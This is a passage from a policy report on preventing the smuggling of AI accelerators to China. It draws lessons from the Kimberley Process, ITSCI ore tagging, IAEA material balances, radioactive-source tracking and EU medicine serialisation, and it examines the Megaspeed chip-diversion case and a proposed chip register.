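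Rebels seized power in the Central African Republic in March 2013, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country two months later. By late 2014, UN investigators estimated that smugglers had since taken about 140,000 carats of diamonds out of the country. Neighbouring Cameroon and the DRC were members and could certify the smuggled stones as their own. The scheme allowed exports to resume from some areas in 2015 and lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups at the scheme's meetings, thinks the embargo did harm. Its *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) argues that embargoes without strong accompanying measures "fuel smuggling and violence instead of stopping them".

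Venezuela failed differently, by reporting almost no diamond exports in the mid-2000s while its miners kept digging. Most of the stones apparently left through Brazil and Guyana. In 2008 Venezuela agreed to stop trading diamonds while it improved its controls, and it returned to the scheme in 2016. The 2025 production table has no entry for Venezuela.

These failures all depended on borders that were easier for traders to cross than for officials to watch. A person can carry several thousand dollars' worth of diamonds in a pocket, and once they are mixed with local stones, a certifying office is unlikely to notice them. Servers are much harder to move unnoticed, but a truck can take them from Singapore to Malaysia in an hour, and a genuine invoice from a local dealer makes a smuggled server look legitimate, as a Ghanaian certificate did for an Ivorian diamond.

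### Marange and the departures

The dispute that most damaged the scheme's reputation was over diamonds that a government controlled. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields in the east of the country. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people that autumn and that the army later used forced labour. The stones were not conflict diamonds under the scheme's definition because the killers worked for the state.

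The Kimberley Process nevertheless restricted exports from Marange in 2009, on the ground that Zimbabwe's controls did not meet its minimum standards. Members argued for two years over when to lift the restriction, and in November 2011 they agreed to let several Marange mining companies export. Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left the following month.

IMPACT, a Canadian group formerly called Partnership Africa Canada, left the Kimberley Process in December 2017 over objections that went beyond Zimbabwe. IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) says that a certificate implies the issuing government can trace a diamond back to where it was mined. IMPACT thought that many governments could not, so shoppers and jewellers were relying on assurances nobody had checked. An unreliable certificate can be worse than none if it persuades buyers to stop asking questions.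 The same could happen with a server company that files a customer's signed statement and considers its own duty done.

### Mixed parcels and the trading hubs

Little of the diamond trade goes straight from a mine to a workshop. According to the Kimberley Process's *Annual Global Summary* (2026), miners produced 98.8 million carats in 2025, but participants exported 264.1 million, so the average carat crossed a border between two and three times. Exports were worth 2.7 times as much as production. GAO found a ratio of about three in 2000, so the scheme has hardly changed how diamonds circulate.

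Export and import records match closely. Exporting countries counted 30,583 certificates and 264.1 million carats, while importing countries counted 30,469 certificates and 263.6 million carats, so both gaps are under half a per cent. Most shipments that leave with a certificate evidently arrive with one. But this match is weak evidence of the diamonds' origin, because the average certificate covered about 8,600 carats, or 1.7 kilograms of diamonds worth roughly $830,000, and a few hundred smuggled carats in a parcel of that size would be very hard to find.

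The United Arab Emirates has no diamond mines, yet it issued 14,537 export certificates in 2025, or 48% of the world total. Dealers in Dubai buy rough diamonds from many countries, sort them by size and quality, and sell them in new parcels, as is normal for a trading centre. When a parcel combines stones from several countries, its new certificate does not have to give their origin. GAO warned in 2002 that experts might identify the source of an unmixed parcel but that mixed stones become virtually untraceable.

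Rough diamonds entered the Emirates at an average of $78 a carat and left at $104, a rise of about a third. Sorting adds some value, and dealers may have exported better stones than they imported while keeping the rest in stock. Campaigners have long suspected that some exporters also undervalue African diamonds to avoid tax and take the profit in Dubai. The totals don't show which explanation matters most.

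### Have conflict diamonds almost disappeared?

Defenders of the scheme point to a steep fall in conflict diamonds. *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, on the scheme's website, puts them at less than 0.1% of world production. In Mining Weekly's *Bloody diamonds entering the market now only 0.2% of global supply*, the head of an international federation of diamond exchanges put them at under 0.2% and called the scheme "totally successful".

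Estimates of conflict diamonds' share of global trade before the Kimberley Process vary widely. The industry puts it at about 4% for the 1990s. Global Witness thinks it may have been as high as 15%, because UN reports suggested that one Angolan rebel group, UNITA, exported about $700 million worth a year in 1996 and 1997, or 10% of the trade alone. The estimates GAO reviewed in 2002 ranged from 3% to 15%, and many relied on what rebel-held areas had produced in the past.

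Whichever figure is right, the share did fall. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the scheme, attributes the end of the original civil wars "in no small part" to the Kimberley Process, but the dates don't fit that claim very well. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first Kimberley certificate, and those in Liberia and the DRC ended in 2003, the scheme's first year. UN sanctions and the national certificates that Angola and Sierra Leone had already introduced may have helped end the wars, but military defeat also contributed. The case for the scheme is better in the years after the wars. Global Witness accepted in 2006 that the scheme had made it harder for rebel diamonds to reach international markets. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports had also risen to more than $140 million by 2005, although peace would have brought some of that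 increase anyway.

The 0.1% figure has a weak basis. It comes from the Kimberley Process, which has published no method that an outsider could repeat. An older version of the Kimberley Process website gave the same figure, citing its own and UN estimates, but only for stones from Côte d'Ivoire, then the one place where rebels held diamond fields. The figure is now used for the whole world. It looks low even for Côte d'Ivoire, because the UN's upper estimate of $23 million would have been about 0.2% of world production, then worth roughly $12 billion.

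The share depends more on the definition than on the arithmetic. The table below uses 2025 production figures to show what the share could be if the scheme counted all diamonds from certain countries.

| Diamonds counted | Share of world production by weight | Share by value |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme's estimate under its current definition | Under 0.1% | Not given |
| All official output of the Central African Republic | 0.11% | 0.16% |
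| All official output of Zimbabwe | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| All official output of Russia | 31.9% | 29.5% |

These are upper limits, since nobody argues that every Zimbabwean stone involves violence. Retailers who sell "ethical" jewellery have a commercial interest in large numbers. Gerstein, who co-founded one such retailer, put the tainted share above 10% in *Heavyweights Brilliant Earth And World Diamond Council Duke It Out* by counting Zimbabwe and Angola. A widely repeated claim of 25% had even less support. JCK's *No, 25% of Diamonds Are Not Blood Diamonds* describes a long email exchange with the researcher responsible, who never really justified the number. The only safe conclusion is that diamonds now finance few rebel armies. But Russia's government taxes its diamond mines while fighting a war in Ukraine, and Russian stones carry valid Kimberley certificates.

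### The plenaries of 2025 and 2026

Members have tried for years to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, and Russia has made agreement harder. At the annual plenary in Dubai in November 2025, African governments backed a text that would have covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reported that the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by states. African delegates replied that wording about state actors would threaten their countries' sovereignty. Hans Merket, a researcher in the civil society coalition, thought the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The United States did not attend, and the meeting ended without choosing a chair for 2026.

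India eventually took the job, but the plenary in New Delhi, which ended on 4 December 2026, also failed to agree on the definition. The new president of the World Diamond Council opened it by asking for "a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The civil society coalition complained that participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and the war in Ukraine.

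The four decisions the plenary did adopt were administrative. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists them as the secretariat's funding, its 2027 budget, arrangements for when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. The working group on monitoring finalised six review reports, and 54 of the 60 participants submitted annual reports for 2025. At six reviews a year, reviewing all 60 participants would take a decade. The coalition said in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, and that too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises.

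The United Arab Emirates tested digital certificates in 2024, and the Kimberley Process has since added digital security features. These should make forgery even harder, but most of the known failures involved genuine certificates.

### The G7's attempt to trace Russian stones

Because the Kimberley Process could not act against Russia, the G7 countries and the EU set up their own controls. At the start of 2024 they banned diamonds shipped directly from Russia. In March they extended the ban to Russian diamonds of one carat or more cut in other countries, and in September they lowered the threshold to half a carat. Customs law normally treats a Russian stone cut in India as Indian, and Indian workshops cut about nine-tenths of the world's diamonds. Importers therefore had to show which mine a polished stone came from, and a Kimberley certificate for a mixed parcel did not contain that information.

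The United States initially relied on importers' own declarations, but the EU wanted an office in Antwerp to inspect rough diamonds and issue a G7 certificate. It also wanted a digital record to follow each stone from there through cutting to the shop. Mining companies had already developed the technology. De Beers, for example, scans rough stones at the source and can match a polished diamond to the scan of the rough it came from. If the first entry in the record is honest, any later swap should be detectable.

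Angola, Botswana and Namibia objected that sending their diamonds through Antwerp would add cost and delay to stones that were never Russian. American support weakened, and the EU postponed the compulsory tracing stage twice, first to March 2025 and then to January 2026. In 2025 Russia exported 29.8 million carats, equal to 95% of what it mined that year, for $2.5 billion. It still had plenty of customers for rough diamonds, though some of the stones may have come from stock and the figures don't show where they went after cutting.

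Tracing every diamond was technically possible, but it imposed costs on the whole trade to catch the output of one country. Accelerators are better suited to tracing because only a few companies design them, each unit already has a serial number, and the firms that would bear most of the cost are already subject to American law.

### Tags on bags of ore: ITSCI

Some mineral schemes attach the proof of origin to the goods. The best known is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which the tin and tantalum industries set up in Central Africa around 2010. Armed groups in the eastern DRC were profiting from tin, tantalum and tungsten ores, and a 2010 US law had just required listed American companies to report whether their products contained these minerals from the region.

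Under ITSCI, a government agent at an approved mine weighs each bag of ore, closes it with a numbered plastic tag and writes the number, weight and date in a logbook. When the bag reaches a processor, staff check the tag against the log, and agents put a new tag on the processed material before export. ITSCI compares the records and looks for anomalies, such as a mine that seems to produce more than its workers could dig. Each bag can therefore be identified individually, unlike a parcel of diamonds.

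The scheme is weakest when the agent attaches the tag. UN investigators have repeatedly reported that agents or traders sold tags or took them to ore from other mines. In 2022 a Global Witness investigation argued that the scheme was laundering smuggled and conflict minerals in the DRC and Rwanda. ITSCI rejected the findings. Later that year the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body whose audits many electronics companies use, stopped recognising ITSCI as a source of assurance.

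In 2024 the M23 rebels captured Rubaya, a major source of tantalum ore in the eastern DRC and one of the scheme's most important areas. UN experts reported that at least 150 tonnes of the ore had since gone to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production. The experts called this the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chains to date. Rwandan ore is also tagged, so the mixture could look properly documented to an overseas buyer.

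Underpaid officials attach the tags, and tagged ore is worth more than untagged ore, so someone is always willing to pay for a tag. Ore is also a powder or gravel, and nothing ties the contents of a closed bag to the number on its tag. Matching an item to its number is a much smaller problem for accelerators, because the manufacturer marks each one and has no reason to sell spare identities. The incentive to pay for a false identity remains, however, and the alleged relabelling in the Houston case suggests that a label on a casing is no harder to remove than a tag on a bag.

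### End-user statements for accelerators

An end-user statement is a signed document in which the buyer of a controlled item names who will hold it, where, and for what purpose, and usually promises not to pass it on without permission. Exporters submit them with many licence applications, and sellers may ask for their own versions before a large order. They are the closest thing accelerators have to a Kimberley certificate, but they are weaker in that usually only the buyer and the named recipient sign them, often before the factory has built the goods, whereas a government official should have seen the diamonds before validating a Kimberley certificate.

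During the Cold War, Western governments had a stronger system for sensitive technology. The buyer's government issued an import certificate confirming that it knew of the purchase and would control any re-export, and its customs service could later verify delivery. BIS dropped most of these requirements in the 2010s.

Requiring a government signature again for servers bound for Malaysia or Thailand would help only if the government that signs has a reason to care whether they stay there. Officials in Congo-Brazzaville were themselves moving the smuggled diamonds, while Ghana's seem mainly to have checked too little. South-East Asian governments have better customs services than either, but they want investment in data centres and lose little if some servers continue to China. The main benefit would be accountability, because a series of false certificates from one ministry would give BIS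 much better evidence that a government tolerates evasion than a smuggling case the ministry could say it knew nothing about.

A seller can guard against forged statements more simply by copying the Kimberley recommendation that the two government offices write to each other directly. It can contact the named end user through an address or telephone number it finds itself, rather than the one on the form. This would catch a smuggler who used a real company's name without its knowledge, but it would fail if the company were a front, as prosecutors say Janford was, or if someone inside the company were part of the scheme.

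The link between paper and object is easier to fix. An end-user statement can list the serial number of every accelerator in the order once the builder has assembled the servers. If one of those chips later turned up in a Chinese university, investigators would know who had broken their promise. A statement that gives only a quantity and a model is closer to a certificate for a mixed parcel of diamonds, because a dishonest buyer can show an inspector other chips of the same type, or the same ones twice.

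The calculation that exposed Congo-Brazzaville also has an equivalent for AI servers. If all 750 servers in the Thai order were eight-H100 machines, at 10 kilowatts each they would have needed about 7.5 megawatts, plus cooling. A licensing officer can ask whether the site named on the form has an electricity connection that large. Epoch AI's suspicion of Megaspeed rests on similar reasoning. As with diamonds, the comparison only exposes large discrepancies. An operator with a real 100-megawatt site in Malaysia could send a tenth of its servers to China, and its electricity connection would still match its paperwork.

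## Counting every item: nuclear material accounting and serial-number registers

Catching an operator that sends a tenth of its servers to China requires counting the servers it has left. The Kimberley Process doesn't count the diamonds a dealer still holds, because its certificates cover only those that cross a border. Nuclear inspectors have counted uranium and plutonium inside civilian plants for more than fifty years, and regulators of medicines and radioactive sources now keep registers of individual items.

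### The nuclear material balance

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these states use their nuclear material peacefully. Each state declares its uranium and plutonium to the agency and sets up a national office to keep the accounts. The accounts treat each plant, or part of one, as a separate area. Operators measure whatever enters or leaves an area, and the national office reports the changes to the agency, usually every month. When one state ships fuel to another, both report it, and the agency matches the two entries.

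About once a year the operator stops work and lists everything on site. Inspectors read the numbers on a sample of fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation to confirm the contents and send some material to a laboratory. Between visits, numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras photograph places such as storage ponds at short intervals. If the seals are intact and the pictures show nothing odd, inspectors can usually accept the last measurement without repeating it.

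The agency then calculates the material balance, which compares what a site should hold, from its records, with what the count found:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power reactor, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies, the difference between the material on the books and the material measured should be exactly zero. At a plant that handles powders or liquids it almost never is, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA assumes a standard error of about 1% of throughput. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the standard error on an annual balance would be 80 kg. If the agency accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it can raise the alarm only when the measured shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard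 errors, or 132 kg. It would then have a 90% chance of detecting a loss only if the true loss were at least 2.93 standard errors (1.645 + 1.282), or about 234 kg.

That is 29 times what the agency calls a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might make one bomb. The agency's deadline for detecting a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

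| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Large plants therefore need more frequent balances, and cameras and instruments that follow the process itself. Even honest operators can report alarming shortfalls. In 2003 Japan disclosed that an older plant at Tokai was 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years, about 3% of what it had handled. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained. Balances can also reveal real losses. At Sellafield in England, a pipe leaked dissolved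 fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium for months before staff found the leak in 2005. A discrepancy in the accounts helped prompt the search.

Accelerators can be counted one by one, like fuel assemblies, whereas powder has to be measured. The balance therefore has no measurement error, and a shortfall of even one chip has a specific cause. Detecting a diversion in time is harder, because a diverted server works as soon as someone plugs it in, while stolen plutonium needs weeks of work before it is a weapon. But a buyer needs months of computing to get much value from the server, so finding a diversion after one month would still deny the buyer most of the benefit. The twice-yearly inventory reports that BIS gets from a few operators are too infrequent to catch a diversion that soon.

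### Why the accounts missed Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and by 1990 IAEA inspectors were visiting its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They counted the declared reactor fuel and found all of it. Iraq was also running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Its scientists were trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges and with calutrons, which use magnets to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them. The agency could in theory demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for undeclared sites and had little intelligence about where to look.

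Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Iraq later admitted to a second plan, made after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel between inspections and quickly build one bomb. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November. Iraq could then have had months to work on it before the next visit, but coalition bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt.

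Iraq's accounts were accurate, but they covered only what it had chosen to declare. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. States that accept it must describe their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or a building on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal undeclared enrichment. Joining is voluntary, though, and the states that cause most concern have the strongest reasons not to join.

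A register of accelerators could have a complete first entry for every chip, because nobody can make an Nvidia chip without TSMC and Nvidia knowing. Nuclear accounts lack this advantage, since Iraq could buy or mine uranium without telling the IAEA. A smuggler can still hide who holds a chip now. A register in 2024 would have listed Janford Realtor, a Florida company, as the owner of the A100s it bought. That entry would have been true on the day of the purchase but useless a month later, unless someone had asked Janford to produce the chips.

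### Radioactive sources and forged licences

The United States already runs a register of individual dangerous objects. Hospitals, oil-drilling firms and food irradiators use sealed capsules of radioactive material, known as sources, which a terrorist could break open to make a "dirty bomb". Since 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required owners to report each larger source, by serial number, to its National Source Tracking System. Makers, sellers and buyers must report every transfer by the end of the next business day, and each owner reconciles its holdings with the register once a year. The system covers roughly 80,000 sources, about as many as there are accelerators in one very large data centre.

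The register has worked reasonably well for the sources it covers, those in the two most dangerous of five categories. In 2007 undercover investigators from GAO, Congress's auditor, tested the weaker controls on smaller sources by inventing a company that had only a postbox, a telephone and a fax machine. The NRC sent it a genuine licence within 28 days. The investigators then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, and two suppliers were willing to sell them enough measuring gauges to assemble a more dangerous amount of radioactive material than the licence allowed.

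The NRC tightened its procedures and told officials to visit unfamiliar applicants. In a test published in 2016, GAO applied for licences three more times using fake companies. Officials in two places turned them down, but those in a third issued a licence. The investigators used the original and an altered copy to get two sellers to agree to separate orders, which together would have reached the level at which the tracking system applies. In 2022 GAO reported that it had skipped the application and forged a licence. Its staff sent copies to two sellers, paid the invoices and had the material shipped, then refused the deliveries so that it went back safely.

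Sellers of the larger sources have to confirm a licence with the regulator, but sellers of the smaller ones could rely on the copy a buyer sent them. Accelerator sales have the same weakness wherever a seller accepts an end-user statement without checking it. The tests also show that buyers can get around a threshold by splitting their orders. If a chip register covered only large clusters, a smuggler could buy 40 servers through each of several companies, so the register should cover every accelerator. This would cost much less for accelerators than for most goods.

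### Serial numbers on medicine packs

Since February 2019, nearly every pack of prescription medicine sold in the EU has carried a square barcode containing a unique serial number. The manufacturer uploads the number to a database run by an industry-funded body, and the pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over, which marks the number as used. If someone scans the same number again, the system raises an alert. Most wholesalers do not have to scan every pack, so the database usually records only when a pack enters the supply chain and when it is dispensed.

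In its first months, the system produced many false alerts, mainly because manufacturers had uploaded data late or pharmacies' scanners misread the codes. Pharmacists learned to often ignore them, which is dangerous in any alarm system. The checks improved, and in October 2023 they helped expose fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic at European wholesalers. The packs had serial numbers copied from genuine ones, but scans showed the numbers as inactive, according to the European Medicines Agency.

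In the United States, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to pass electronic records to one another for each pack. There is no central database, so investigators who want a pack's history have to ask each company in turn. Congress allowed ten years for the change, but the Food and Drug Administration then postponed enforcement, and its exemption for small pharmacies was due to last until November 2026. In 2022, before that ten-year period ended, the drugmaker Gilead said distributors had sold more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines, worth over $250 million, with false papers that traced them back to Gilead.

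A similar system for accelerators could not take thirteen years, because several generations of chips would become obsolete before it worked. The EU model, in which the manufacturer registers each pack and a pharmacist must scan it, is quicker to build. But it depends on pharmacists, who are licensed, easy to find and have little reason to hide a pack. For accelerators, the data centre that installs the chips would have to do the scanning, and a smuggler's customer in China will not scan anything. A central register would therefore have to flag any chip that left the factory months ago and that no data centre has reported installing.

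### The gap at Megaspeed

Applying a material balance to a single company shows how useful the method is and how much it depends on the records. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, traces the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In 2023, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a firm controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November she sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and later became Nvidia's biggest customer in South-East Asia. C4ADS describes its ultimate ownership as opaque and possibly linked to China.

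Bloomberg added up Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. According to a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment across its sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The company was new, so its opening stock was zero, and neither it nor Nvidia has described any onward shipments:

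0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors unaccounted for

At the average import price of about $34,000, those processors cost $1.7 billion. Epoch AI rates them at 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to be from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. That is around 140 times the capacity at which a data centre starts to count as "significant" under the November 2026 rule.

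### Possible innocent explanations

A shortfall means that the count does not match the records, but it does not prove smuggling. Ordinary mistakes or business decisions could account for part of the 50,000.

| Possible explanation | Effect on the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips arrived after Nvidia's count | Would cut it to about 32,500 if the count came before November 2025 | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 chips that month |
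| The chips were in warehouses | Could close it completely | Nvidia says it found hardware in warehouses but has given no total |
| The customs figures count some chips twice | Could cut it by an unknown amount | A server moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear as an import in both |
| Megaspeed lawfully sold or returned some chips | Could cut it by an unknown amount | None made public |
| Some imports went to other countries, such as Thailand | Would widen it, because total imports would exceed 136,000 | Megaspeed has a Thai subsidiary, and the customs figures cover only Malaysia and Indonesia |

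The warehouse explanation is the most plausible. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Megaspeed bought most of its processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule was due to require permits. A company that expected to lose access to the chips had good reason to buy before its data centres were ready. Still, leaving $1.7 billion of fast-ageing hardware unused for months is expensive for a company that had less than $6 million in cash at the end of 2023.

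The available numbers also don't fit together well. More than half of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported, or over 68,000, were Blackwells, yet Cryptopolitan reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells at its data centres. If that were the whole Blackwell count, more than 60,000 would be missing, which is larger than the entire gap of 50,000 chips. Nvidia would also have had to find around 80,000 older chips, when Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000. Perhaps the few thousand came from an early round of visits, or Megaspeed acquired older chips from other companies inside the region. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in Nvidia's count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed. In that case, part of the gap could be sales missing from Nvidia's list rather than missing chips.

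The figure for receipts is also unsettled. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a letter in which senators put Megaspeed's purchases between March 2024 and June 2025 at nearly $12 billion, more than two and a half times the customs total. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals totalling $13.3 billion. But *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and that Reuters could not establish which deals were completed.

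The contracts do suggest a lawful use for a large stock of Blackwells. The records list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with a deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and another entry of $1.52 billion for 440. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, roughly the price of a rack with 72 accelerators. If the systems were such racks and the two entries do not overlap, they would contain about 76,000 chips. Under the contract, Alibaba would use the chips remotely in data centres outside China, which was generally legal until November 2026. Each rack needs well over 100 kilowatts, so 1,055 of them would draw more than 100 megawatts. Investigators should be able to find out whether Megaspeed ever had access to that much power.

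### Who did the counting

Nvidia, which had sold much of the hardware, did most of the publicly known counting. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that the processors its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were where they should be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. It also said it had checked additional warehouses, but did not say how many chips they held. Stanciuc, writing about the later imports, reports that two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that. If the two operators are right, the figure of 86,000 may be too high.

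Nvidia's accounts of when it stopped selling to Megaspeed are also hard to reconcile. It says it banned sales in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department has since allowed. But in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Malaysian trade records show that 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arrived for Megaspeed that same month. They may have come from a middleman who had bought them earlier, in which case Nvidia's ban did not control its products after their first sale.

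Nvidia's independence became a bigger issue in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He resigned and was reinstated 11 days later. US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies and Reuters could not verify. Either way, whoever counts the chips for a register should have no stake in the result. The IAEA does not let a nuclear plant's operator verify the plant's inventory, let alone the company that supplied the fuel.

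### The American investigation

In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The departments did not give the result of the visit or say whether the agents saw any servers, most of which should have been in Malaysia and Indonesia. After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

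Stanciuc (2026) summarises a less orderly account from The New York Times in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and told Kessler, who replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still feared the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. House Democrats are now investigating how much influence Nvidia had, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

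On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List along with six related companies, including its parent, its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips (Liang 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout, and says that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Justice Department had not announced charges against the company by early December, more than two years after Commerce began looking into it.

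The strongest physical evidence so far is a single rack. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the firms, Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for the loan, and that Bloomberg traced the rack to its Taiwanese builder, Gigabyte. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed ordinary commercial cooperation. Gigabyte says the rack was a licensed sample that it sent to Malaysia in late 2025 (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026), but nobody has confirmed how it reached Shanghai. The rack holds 72 accelerators, about 0.14% of the gap, and may never have belonged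 to Megaspeed. But because Gigabyte could look up the rack's identity, reporters learned more about it in a few days than the public has learned about the other chips in a year.

Jensen Huang told Congress in December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China without the company's knowledge, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Not knowing can protect a seller from liability, but Avellar and Grunewald note that a seller must ask questions when a sale shows suspicious signs, and may not protect itself by avoiding the information. A register would make it harder to claim ignorance, since with one Nvidia could have seen in 2025 that tens of thousands of chips had no reported location.

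### What a chip register would contain

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry, backed by random inspections, in a 2023 working paper for CNAS. The registry would be a central record of every advanced accelerator's serial number, owner and location. Nvidia or the server builder would make the first entry at the factory. The seller and the buyer would both have to report each sale, and data centres would regularly confirm which chips they hold. Software could then calculate a balance for every owner and flag sales that only one side has reported. With such a record, BIS could have calculated Megaspeed's balance without customs data, and dated entries would have shown whether late arrivals explained the gap.

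The database would be small compared with Europe's medicine system, which handles billions of packs a year. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of around 22 million at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is probably of the same order of magnitude, since older, slower chips partly offset the faster Blackwells.

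The difficult part is keeping the entries accurate. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for inspections by putting genuine-looking labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers. A register based only on the numbers on the casings would count those dummies as real. A data centre could instead build its inventory from replies that recent chips sign with their built-in cryptographic keys, which a dummy cannot do.

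BIS has the clearest legal authority to run the register. It could extend to other buyers the inventory rules it already imposes on Data Center Validated End Users, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. But they also say that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. Nvidia and the server builders have better data and software, but each sale they question may cost them money. Under the EU's model, manufacturers pay for the database and public regulators supervise it. The most workable arrangement is probably for manufacturers to supply the data and pay for the register, for BIS to hold the data, and for independent auditors to check it against the chips in the racks. Avellar and Grunewald favour accredited auditors, though BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

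Foreign governments and companies may not want Washington to hold a record of where their computing power is, which spies would also value. The IAEA had to promise strict confidentiality before states would give it similar information. An international body could be more acceptable, but states agreed even to the Additional Protocol only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and there is no treaty on accelerators for such a body to enforce. Export licences are a more practical way to require registration. Since 1992 the main nuclear exporters have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. BIS could likewise make registration a condition of a licence to export accelerators to Malaysia or Singapore.

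### When an owner abroad resells

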